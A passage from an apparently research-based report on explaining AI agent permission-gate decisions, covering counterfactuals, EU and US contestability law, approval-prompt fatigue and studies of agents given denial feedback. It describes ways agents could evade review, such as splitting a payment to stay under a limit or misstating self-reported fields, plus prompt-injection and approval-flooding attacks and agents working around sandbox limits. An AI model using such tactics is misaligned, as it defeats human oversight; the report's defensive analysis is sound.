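Here the minimal sufficient reason is more useful than a counterfactual. It shows that the gate blocks *every* outside email with personal data and this declared intent, so the employee can object by naming cases the rule should not cover. The counterfactuals show that the gate would have allowed the email without personal data, to an internal address or with another declared intent. These are ways around the rule, and they don't suggest that anything is wrong with it. She also needs to know the rule's purpose, which is in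 neither explanation. Her objection applies to a class of requests, so the remedy is to change the rule, whereas the contractor's temporary login justifies only a single exception.

A gate can allow a harmful action. For example, a traveller asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking for two. The gate checks that she made the booking and that the fare permits cancellation, then allows the call, and her companion arrives at the airport without a ticket.

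The gate would have blocked the cancellation if someone else had made the booking, or if the fare had not permitted it. The companion can check each of these conditions against the facts. If the fare did not permit cancellation, the second counterfactual shows her which value the gate had wrong. If both values were right, the fault is that the gate never checked whether she agreed, and the counterfactuals can't show this because they include only fields the gate has. Her main difficulty comes earlier, though, because nobody told her that an agent had acted or that a gate had approved the action.

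### Who chooses the counterfactual

An operator who gives only true counterfactuals can still mislead. After the false alarm about "password: choose your own", the operator could truthfully tell the user that an internal address would have worked. This sounds like helpful advice, but it draws attention away from the detector. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking" and would prefer that the operator give the core reason for each decision. Huang and Grote reply that the core reason is still not enough for contesting a decision. Even if race was not the main reason for a rejection, an applicant who would have succeeded had only their race been different has grounds to contest it.

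Where the rules are few enough, showing every minimal counterfactual means the operator cannot choose which ones to show. It also addresses a problem with combinations that Huang and Grote raise. A black woman whose application failed might also have failed as a white woman or as a black man, and succeeded only as a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss their combined effect. With k suspect features there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, so 3 features give 7 and 10 features give 1,023. A program can test all of these for a gate like GlassGate, and the complete list will include race and sex as a pair if both have to change.

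Even the complete list of minimal counterfactual sets can fail to reveal that a gate treats customers unequally. Suppose a gate allows refunds of up to $400 for customers with local names and $300 for everyone else, and a customer with a foreign name asks for $450. The only minimal counterfactual set is the amount, because the gate would block a $450 refund under any name. The list is correct about this decision, but it omits the unequal limits, which will matter if the customer asks for $350 next time.

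No complete list exists for a model judge, and Huang and Grote propose letting people pose several of their own queries. Behm could then test both his personality score and his race, without relying on the employer to pick the right one. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have "what-if" access to the model for a limited set of inputs.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. Anyone who receives an adverse decision could request access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered inputs to the same version of the system that made the decision. The organization would have to keep the logs for three years. In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, but the result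 does not automatically reverse the decision, so this is a trigger standard in Huang and Grote's terms.

With 50 queries to GlassGate, a user could try every variation of a request that changes a single field, since there are always fewer than 40, and still have some queries left for variations that change two fields. If the judge is a language model and a reliable majority takes 11 runs, as it did on average in the experiment on repeated verdicts, 50 queries are enough for only the original request and three alternatives.

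People also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the problem to a doctor asking a patient what might explain a headache. The patient knows the facts of his own life but not which ones matter. So they suggest that case workers with legal, technical and subject knowledge help choose the queries. For a company's internal gate, someone on the security team who didn't write the disputed rule could do this.

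Both sides could abuse the procedure. Repeated queries help an attacker work out how the gate decides, which is one reason for the cap on queries. The organization could make its system behave better in test mode than in use, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unfamiliar inputs, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

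Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Of these, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least partial access to the system's inputs, outputs or logic, and in 1 of the 11 where they had not. The quality of the organization's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among cases with access, the success rate was 94% both after a detailed explanation and after none.

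The comparison is weak evidence of cause and effect, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers decline cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. Stewart also counted borderline claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants would probably do better anyway. The flat result for explanations is more interesting, since better explanations should have helped if they were what claimants lacked. But people who already have the evidence may not need an explanation.

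### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed rules. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organization holds about them and, at least for decisions under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

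The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her indicated very good credit. The court said the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view and contest the decision. It confirmed a genuine right to an explanation, which an organization cannot satisfy by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process.

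The court also treated counterfactuals as one suitable form of explanation, but it did not require them. According to the CJEU's press release, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a variation in their personal data would have changed the result. This wording covers only personal data, which for a gate would include the caller's role or a customer's payment history, but often not the tool or the scope level.

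Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They argue that it already entitles people to see the values used in a decision, test alternative inputs and submit further evidence. They rely partly on a recital, a passage in the regulation's preamble, which the CJEU (2023) quotes in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under this recital, organizations should correct factors that make personal data inaccurate and minimize the risk of errors. The right to express a view fairly directly supports a right to submit further evidence. The argument for a right to test inputs is weaker, since recitals are not binding and no court has recognized such a right in these cases.

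Most blocked tool calls fall outside Article 22. A delayed email rarely has a significant effect on anyone, but a blocked refund or benefit payment can. The threshold may be fairly low, given that CK's case concerned €10 a month. An escalated request normally falls outside too, because a person makes the decision. But if that person always follows the gate's recommendation, the recommendation may count as the decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the court treated the credit scores in both cases as decisions because a bad score in effect settled the outcome.

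Article 15 can help even when Article 22 does not apply. GlassGate's count of prior violations is personal data if it relates to an identifiable employee. She can then ask for it and have it corrected, whether or not the blocked email affected her significantly.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The organization that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the Act leaves the GDPR intact, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

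The right in Article 86 formally exists already, but on a natural reading people can make little use of it before December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not among the exceptions, but the sections that classify systems as high-risk are. For the types of system that Article 86 covers, those sections apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under a transitional rule, operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date come under the Act only if the design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The Act's definition of an AI system is also meant to leave out software that only executes rules written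 by people, so a gate like GlassGate may not count as one by itself, although the agent it controls would.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. By that standard, "blocked by policy" would hardly be enough to explain a gate's decision. Stewart points out that a notice may cite a high debt-to-income ratio without giving the applicant a way to check the lender's calculation or test whether a correction would change the decision. The lender does not have to include a counterfactual.

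The table applies these rules to four blocked calls. It assumes that the block settles the matter and that no person makes the decision.

| Blocked call | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86, once usable | US adverse-action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's agent sends notes with a password | no | no | no |
| A shop's agent refunds $1,500 to a customer | possibly | no | no |
| A bank's agent grants a loan | yes | probably | yes, for a US lender |
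| A public agency's agent releases a benefit payment | yes | probably | not under the credit rules |

For the first call, and for most calls inside a company, any right to contest has to come from the operator's own policy.

### Records and reviewers

An appeal needs more than an explanation. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: people may not know the reason for the decision, may be unable to test the reason they were given, may have nowhere to appeal, may face a reviewer without clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected. Counterfactuals can help with the first two.

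Agent systems seem poorly equipped to let people challenge or reverse an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly described which tools the agent used and 37 what records it left, but only 2 clearly described how to undo or repair an action, and only 1 how someone could challenge it. That one was a general paper on contestable AI and did not describe a running agent. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the figures cover only what the documents disclose. The systems may have controls that their makers did not write about, but an affected person can't use an appeal route she doesn't know exists.

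For an appeal against a gate's decision, the operator should keep:

- the value of every field as the gate read it, and where each value came from
- the version of the rules in force and, for a model judge, the model version, its instructions and the full text it read
- the verdict, the rule that matched and the harm that the rule was written to prevent
- the user's request and the authority under which the agent acted
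- an identifier for the action, which also appears in any notice to the people it affected

The first two items let a reviewer run the decision again. The employee with the CV needs the third, which operators can easily forget to record because the gate works without it. The fourth shows whether anyone asked for what the agent did. The last is for people like the stranded traveller. Shi and DiFranzo note that she may also need to know which organization is responsible and how to ask for a correction, but that she doesn't need the whole log. They recommend separate views of one record for users, auditors and affected people, because complete logs contain other people's messages and credentials.

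The reviewer needs information that the gate did not have. Someone who looks only at the same ten fields can catch a misapplied rule, but won't learn about the contractor's temporary login or the companion who never agreed to the cancellation. The reviewer also should not depend on the agent's account of events. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 4 of the 63 documents clearly described a checker independent of the component that had acted. A second run of the same model on the same text is likely to repeat the original mistake.

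Finally, the reviewer needs the power to fix each kind of fault, by correcting a field, granting an exception, or having a rule changed for everyone it wrongly affects. A blocked email may be useless if it is released a week later, so the operator should set a deadline for reviews. An action that the gate allowed may be impossible to reverse. The airline can rebook or compensate the companion, but it cannot get her onto the flight she missed.

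## Explaining an escalation to the person who must decide

An escalation has a person review an action before it happens. If the gate had held the airline cancellation for approval, someone could have asked the companion before she lost her seat.

The person who reviews an escalated call has to decide whether it should run as it stands. She needs to know why the gate escalated it, what her approval will let the agent do, and what would have made the case a clear allow or a clear block. An explanation for a blocked agent only has to identify which change, if any, would get its call allowed.

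### Why the gate asks, and what an approval permits

A gate may escalate because a rule reserves the case for a person, or because one of the gate's judgments is uncertain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a gate that escalates for both reasons. A language model sorts tools into categories such as spending money or deleting something, and the user sets each category to allow, ask or never. The gate also asks the user when the model's confidence in its sorting is below 0.6.

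What the reviewer has to do depends on which of the two causes led to the escalation. If she chose to be asked about spending, she has to decide whether she wants this purchase. If the model was unsure what a tool does, she has to find that out, and she may know less about it than the model. Asking in uncertain cases also caught few mistakes in a simulation. The model's errors let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped, and sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its errors.

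An approval can cover more than the action on the screen. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Even a one-time approval can allow more than it appears to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes any code in the script.

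*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" A plain statement of what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it would help a reviewer more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends this.

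### A pair of counterfactuals for one payment

Suppose a company's agent asks to pay an invoice of $1,400 from Northfield Supplies. The agent's user has a limit of $1,000 per payment, and Northfield is on the company's list of approved payees. The gate has three rules:

- It allows a payment within the limit to an approved payee.
- It blocks a payment above the limit to any other payee.
- It escalates all other payments.

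The gate escalates this payment because it exceeds the limit but goes to an approved payee. Two single-field counterfactuals lead to an allow: an amount of at most $1,000 or a limit of at least $1,400. The only one that leads to a block is a payee who is not on the approved list. The explanation for the reviewer could read: "This payment is $400 over the limit. The gate would have allowed any amount up to $1,000. It would have blocked this amount if Northfield had not been an approved payee."

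The counterfactual towards an allow tells the reviewer that the company wants her to judge whether the extra $400 is justified, so she can compare the invoice with the order. The counterfactual towards a block tells her that the payment wasn't refused outright because Northfield is on the list. She should also check that Northfield belongs there, because if it doesn't, the gate should have blocked the payment. With only the first counterfactual, she might never look at the payee.

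The explanation leaves out the counterfactual about the limit because raising the limit would also let through every later payment of up to $1,400 to an approved payee, whereas approving the invoice lets through only one payment.

The payee and the amount can swap roles in a different payment. If the agent requests an $800 payment to a new supplier, the gate escalates it, but would allow it if the payee were approved and block it if the amount were above $1,000. The reviewer now has to judge the supplier, and the small amount prevents a block. The generic message "This payment requires approval" would not distinguish the two cases.

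If a language model is the judge, both counterfactuals are only estimates, so the reviewer may see two probabilities instead of two clear conditions.

### Do counterfactuals improve people's decisions?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested an arrangement similar to such a pair. Participants used six features of a house to judge whether it would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the prediction. When the model was wrong, the second group gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. The second group took no longer, but its answers matched correct predictions slightly less often.

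*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Participants estimated whether each of four people earned more than the median, based on 20 characteristics, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Evidence for and against each answer did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged with it only superficially. This may be partly because 20 characteristics are harder to weigh than six. In the group that tested the framework, participants also had to click a button to see any evidence.

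In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew used counterfactuals, which neither of the previous experiments did. Seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed videos of stroke patients' exercises, first alone and then with an AI system's output. Everyone used one version of the system that showed which features had mattered and another that also showed counterfactuals.

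With counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs, but also 10 fewer of the 51 correct ones. Decisions took 75 seconds on average instead of 57. The system was wrong in five of every eight cases, which favours anything that makes people more sceptical. If the same rates held elsewhere, and rejecting a correct output were as bad as accepting a wrong one, the counterfactuals would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 70% of the time.

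The form of the counterfactual may also matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI system's help. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved the estimates compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. The difference between the two forms was not significant, and neither affected how long people took. For the payment, this is a modest reason to write "any amount up to $1,000" instead of "$1,000". People who saw ranges were also more willing to leave the estimate to the AI, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

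People tend to overrate how much counterfactual explanations help them. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reviews experiments in which participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than matching causal explanations but predicted an AI system's decisions no better with them. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports a partial exception in one of its four experiments. Participants made more accurate decisions of their own after counterfactual explanations, but the AI's outputs in that experiment were all correct.

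Counterfactuals can also persuade people. In experiments by Byrne and colleagues, people chose between two programmes against a disease and then learned that an AI system proposed the other one. Without an explanation, about a fifth to a quarter switched. When the system added that, in earlier cases, the outcome would have been worse under the programme they had chosen, between a third and nearly half switched. A causal explanation had no such effect. A single counterfactual on an approval screen may therefore push reviewers towards one answer, so an operator should not judge the screen by how helpful reviewers find it.

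### How people handle approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes a whole piece of work in words, which may make it easier to judge than a command, though some users probably reject plans simply because they prefer another approach.

Attention also declines with repetition. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Many users avoid the prompts. Sixty-two percent have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command that began with "python".

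An attacker can exploit this fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attack that floods the approver with requests. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and limiting them only reduced its success rate to between 45% and 60% for most designs.

Yan's trial involved people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

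| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions carried out | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40% | 40% | 142 s |
| A model, or the participant if the model escalated | 10 | 46% | 46% | 120 s |
| The participant's own rules, or the participant if a rule said "ask" | 10.9 | 67% | 60% | 129 s |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is rough because Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, and they saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about.

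Results from medical and house-price tasks may not carry over to agents, mainly because people decide on agent actions so quickly. Participants who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each, while Lee and Chew's counterfactuals alone added 18 seconds to a decision. Most agent requests are also harmless, and an explanation that made people refuse a fifth of the harmless ones would soon lead them to turn the gate off.

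Other differences favour agent approvals. Participants in the house-price studies could not look up the right answer, but a reviewer can open the invoice. A gate that escalates also gives her no recommendation to follow blindly. Yan's trial is the closest to real agent approvals, but every participant saw the same descriptions of the actions, so it does not measure the effect of explanations.

Some evidence suggests that explanations work best when shown selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against an AI system's recommendation. Showing them only when users' trust in the system was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it made high-trust decisions worse than showing none.

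### Refusing, asking or logging

How often a reviewer sees an explanation depends on how often the gate escalates an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to frequent prompts was a model reviewer that users had little or no control over.

Claude Code's auto mode refuses some actions even if the user wants them. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. After most other blocks, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Codex's agent does the same when its automatic reviewer blocks an action.

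Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, separate the verdict from the response to it. Their research gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the agent's call and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The lowest score counts for the whole sequence, so one step that nobody can reverse reduces it to 0. An operator can then choose among three policies:

- The first refuses the call if the gate finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.
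- Another asks the user "Do you confirm? (yes/no)" if there is no way to undo the call, unless her recent messages already contain a word of consent.
- The last one never blocks and only writes a log entry.

Only the refusal policy has verified results. It raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and it often lowered the score of stronger agents. The question to the user has two weaknesses: a "yes" to an earlier question could count as consent to this call, and the prompt does not mention the step she could not undo, which is what she most needs to know.

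Asking makes sense when the person has information that the gate lacks, such as whether the company ordered Northfield's goods. If nobody in the company may authorize an action, the gate should block it. If the action is minor and easy to undo, a log entry is enough.

### When the explanation draws attention away from the danger

An explanation that names one decisive field may lead the reviewer to overlook everything else. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) measured a similar effect with eye tracking. Thirty people searched images of moulds for faults with the help of an AI system, which highlighted the suspected fault in one condition. When the highlight was in the right place, they looked at the fault in 93.9% of trials, compared with 73.5% without highlights. When it was in the wrong place, they looked at the real fault in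 only 53.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% without highlights. They also spent less time searching the rest of the mould.

Experts can be misled too. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with 36% accuracy when they had no recommendation. Their accuracy fell to 26% when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation of the features behind it.

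Suppose an attacker sends the company an invoice in Northfield's name but with his own bank account, and the gate compares only the payee's name with the list. Both counterfactuals remain true. The reviewer checks the amount, sees that Northfield is an approved payee, and approves the payment. The counterfactual towards a block may reassure her, because it shows that the gate stops large payments to unknown payees. A pair of counterfactuals points her to more than one field, but it cannot include an account number that the gate never reads.

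The approval screen should therefore show the payment's effect first, including which account will receive the money and whether the company has paid into it before. It could also state that the gate checked the name but not the account. For large payments, the reviewer could record her own view before she sees the explanation, as Lee and Chew's participants did. An operator can test whether any of this helps by planting harmless test requests with a simulated danger that the gate's fields don't capture, and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without the counterfactuals.

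### What the agent learns about avoiding review

If the agent also receives the counterfactual that would lead to an allow, it learns how to avoid the reviewer. If it knows that the gate allows payments of up to $1,000 to Northfield, it can pay the invoice in two instalments of $700, and nobody will review either. Avoiding review is even easier when the gate relies on a field that the agent fills in itself. If the gate skipped the prompt for calls that came directly from the user, the agent would only have to claim that this call did. *Approve What, Exactly?* therefore concludes that a call's origin, as the agent states it, is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

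The operator can show the pair to the reviewer and tell the agent only that the payment is awaiting approval. The agent may still work out the limit by seeing which payments go through. A rule that adds up all payments to the same payee over a week would escalate the second instalment even if the agent knew the limit.

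## How agents respond when told why they were blocked

An agent that learns why the gate held or blocked a call can use the information to fix the problem rather than to avoid review. Many denials concern a missing confirmation, a skipped step or a recipient the user never named, which an agent can often correct once it knows. Three experiments from 2026 varied the message that a blocked agent received and left the gate's rules unchanged. In all three, agents completed more tasks with specific feedback than with a bare denial, but the difference was clearly larger than chance in only one.

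### A bare denial compared with the broken rule

*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rules it had broken, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Each model attempted every task once per condition, for a total of 1,390 sessions per condition.

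| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions behind those calls | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After a bare denial, agents repeated the call and got the same denial 30% of the time, compared with 22% after a denial with feedback. But the smallest model's rate was 22% in both conditions.

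An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer, and the gate then let the action run. The rise from 5.5% to 9.1% is statistically significant (p = 0.02), as chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. More than 90% of blocked actions still never ran, but many of them should not have, because after most denials the right response was to make a different call or none at all.

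With feedback, task success rose for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, but the overall rise of 2 points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Thirty-five sessions with feedback contained a recovered action and ended in a completed task, compared with 25 without feedback. Those ten extra sessions account for only 0.7 points of the overall rise.

With feedback, the largest model recovered ten actions instead of three, but its task success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. It completed 43 tasks only in the bare-denial condition and 30 only in the feedback condition. In 35 of the 43, the agent in the feedback condition never received a denial, so feedback cannot have caused the failure. The agent and the simulated customer both vary their replies at random, so two sessions on the same task can diverge from the first message. Excluding the tasks on which neither condition produced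 a denial leaves 13 completed only in the bare-denial condition and 9 only in the feedback condition, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52).

The same reasoning applies to the other four models, whose gains may also come partly from sessions without a denial. A better test would save each session at the moment of the denial and continue it several times with each message.

### Feedback to agents under attack

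Ma and colleagues compared three responses to blocked calls in sessions where an attacker had planted instructions in the text the agent read. They chose 70 cases in which their gate, MetaPermit, had blocked calls, two for each combination of seven groups of tasks and five kinds of attack. The agent, MiniMax-M2.7, received full feedback, the generic message "Tool call denied", or no message.

Full feedback includes the failed condition and an instruction to continue only with calls needed for the user's original goal. Where possible, it also includes the unsupported value, such as an account number that did not come from the user's request.

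| Message | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a denial | Two or more denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Generic | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| None | 50.0% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The last two columns cover only cases where the gate denied a call. "Recovery" in this study means the agent completed the user's task after the denial, whereas in LeanGuard it means the blocked action itself later ran. An agent should drop a call that an attacker planted, so LeanGuard's measure would make little sense here.

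Full feedback did best in every column, tying with the generic message on attacks. But the sample is small, and Ma and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. The gap between 60.0% and 52.9% is five tasks. The 2.9% of attacks that succeeded is two cases, and these may be false alarms. In the main experiment with the same model, the benchmark's checker flagged six attacks as successful against MetaPermit, but in all six the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning. Zero successful attacks in 70 cases also doesn't show that full feedback is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as 4%, at 95% confidence.

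*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its gate stores tool calls and results in database tables and tracks which records each argument came from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt, and an advertisement in an email tells the agent to buy diet pills as well. Both product numbers are valid, but only the shirt's comes from the user's order history, so the gate blocks the diet pill purchase.

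The agent then receives the condition that failed, the tables from which the arguments should come, and a message written for that rule, such as "Buy shirt from order history". To retry, it has to write a database query that selects the arguments from those tables. The gate checks the result and its origin, then runs the tool or returns the next violation.

Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a violation, using Qwen3 235B as the agent. They tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases in online shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The table shows the change in task success compared with the same agent without a gate.

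| After a violation | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| The session ends | −36.2% |
| The agent reads "You have violated a security policy" and may retry | −10.5% |
| The agent receives the specific feedback and may retry | +6.5% |

Attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three, because the gate applies the same rules whatever it tells the agent. The researchers again report no significance test, but with this many cases, the 17-point gap between the two kinds of retry is hard to attribute to chance.

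The cause of the gap is less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules in this study separately for each task, based on the user's request, and the researchers checked them by hand. A rule such as "Buy shirt from order history" therefore tells the agent how to do the task as well as why its call failed. That may be why the agent did better than it had with no gate. A company's general rule against emailing passwords could not help in this way.

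### Systems that tested only one kind of message

FORGE, the gate by Palumbo and colleagues, always returns a reason and a suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled airline and shop tasks in 1,968 sessions. The gate denied at least one call in 199 sessions, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those (80%). Because the gate always gives feedback, these results don't show how much the feedback contributed to task completion.

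In task and model combinations with at least one denial, the gate raised task success from 38.6% to 69.7% for the airline and from 74.0% to 82.3% for the shop. Blocking alone could account for much of this improvement. An agent that wrongly cancels a reservation may fail its task as soon as the cancellation runs, so blocking the call leaves it a chance to succeed even if it learns nothing about the reason.

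Another FORGE experiment shows more directly how an agent follows feedback. Several agents jointly assessed drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from a US government database. When no gate enforced this rule, they skipped the approval step in all 15 sessions. With the gate, they received 40 denials. After a denial, the agent usually read the message, called the registration tool and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without the gate, and the extra steps added about eight seconds and one cent per session.

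Coding agents often get no explanation. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 89 programming and system administration tasks, restricting the agents' network access, file access and privileges without telling them. When an agent hit a limit, it saw only an ordinary error, such as a refused connection or a read-only file system.

Under the strictest settings, every model lost between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points of task success, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. On the 82 tasks that the researchers showed to be solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. More agents ran out of time (16.4% of runs, up from 12.0%) or submitted a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). Agents rarely gave up early (2.7%, up from 2.4%).

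The agents were especially persistent in trying to reach the network. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 privilege denials. The team also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest settings. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source code or finding substitute data.

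A message saying that company policy blocks a site might have prevented some of these attempts, since a bare error can look like a temporary fault. None of the agents in the study received an explanation, so the results can't show whether it would have helped.

Feedback can also be accurate but useless. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. When given the instruction to authenticate the user before any action, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. "Authenticate the user first" would accurately explain every denial, but no agent could act on it. NOMOS automatically checks for such rules before the gate goes into use.

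An agent that retries may be blocked even though the user has said yes, if an earlier call used up the confirmation. When Yu and colleagues replayed their finished rules over recorded sessions that had succeeded without a gate, the rules refused five of the six calls to one tool, mainly for this reason. A message that mentions only a missing confirmation will seem to contradict the conversation, so it also needs to explain that the earlier confirmation no longer counts and that the agent has to ask again.

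### How close the feedback came to a counterfactual

The studies gave agents several kinds of explanation, and most combined more than one.

| Study | What a blocked agent receives | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD* | the failed rules, the evidence and a hint | a rule and an obligation |
| Ma and colleagues | the failed condition, an instruction and sometimes the unsupported value | an obligation |
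| Summers and colleagues | the failed condition, a message and the permitted sources | a rule and a suggestion |
| Palumbo and colleagues | a reason and a suggestion | a reason and a suggestion |
| Davidovich and colleagues | an ordinary system error | no explanation |

An obligation specifies what the agent must do to continue. It resembles a counterfactual, but meeting it does not guarantee that the gate will allow the next call. LeanGuard's feedback comes close to providing that guarantee. The gate allows a call to a permitted tool only if the call meets every requirement, so the complete list of failed requirements covers everything that has to change, as long as fixing one does not break another. The agent still has to work out which values would meet the requirements.

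FORGE's feedback combines the two kinds of formal explanation. When an agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret file and then tries to email someone outside the company, the reason given is "Action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input." This names all three conditions of the rule, so it works as a minimal sufficient reason. The feedback also suggests avoiding email to external addresses. This suggestion concerns only the recipient, which is the one condition the agent can still change, because it cannot undo having read the document and the file. If no other rule blocks the call, the suggestion points to a single-field counterfactual, though it does not specify that an internal address would work.

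MetaPermit's message that the user did not specify the recipient also identifies one field but gives no value that would pass, though Alice's agent can find one by rereading her request. Summers and colleagues give the agent the most detail by returning the failed condition itself. One of their rules lets an agent include a social security number in its answer only if the number belongs to the patient the user asked about. The agent can tell from this condition that it could comply by leaving the number out or by using the right patient's record.

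None of these studies compared a true minimal counterfactual, whether it changes one field or several, with another explanation of the same denial. They therefore don't show whether a message such as "the gate would have allowed an internal address" helps an agent more than the name of the rule does, or whether it leads to more abuse.

GlassGate would suit such a test because a program can compute every minimal counterfactual for it. One group of agents could receive a counterfactual about a field they cannot misstate, such as the recipient, and another group could receive one about a self-attested field, such as the declared intent. The experiment would have to record whether the gate allowed the next call and whether that call still caused the harm.

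### Recovered calls and the purpose of the rule

LeanGuard counts an action as recovered when its own gate lets the action run. This shows that the action met the conditions the rule tests, but not that it was consistent with what the operator wanted. Similarly, FORGE's drug-safety agents completed the approval step every time, but this doesn't show whether the approval involved any real scrutiny.

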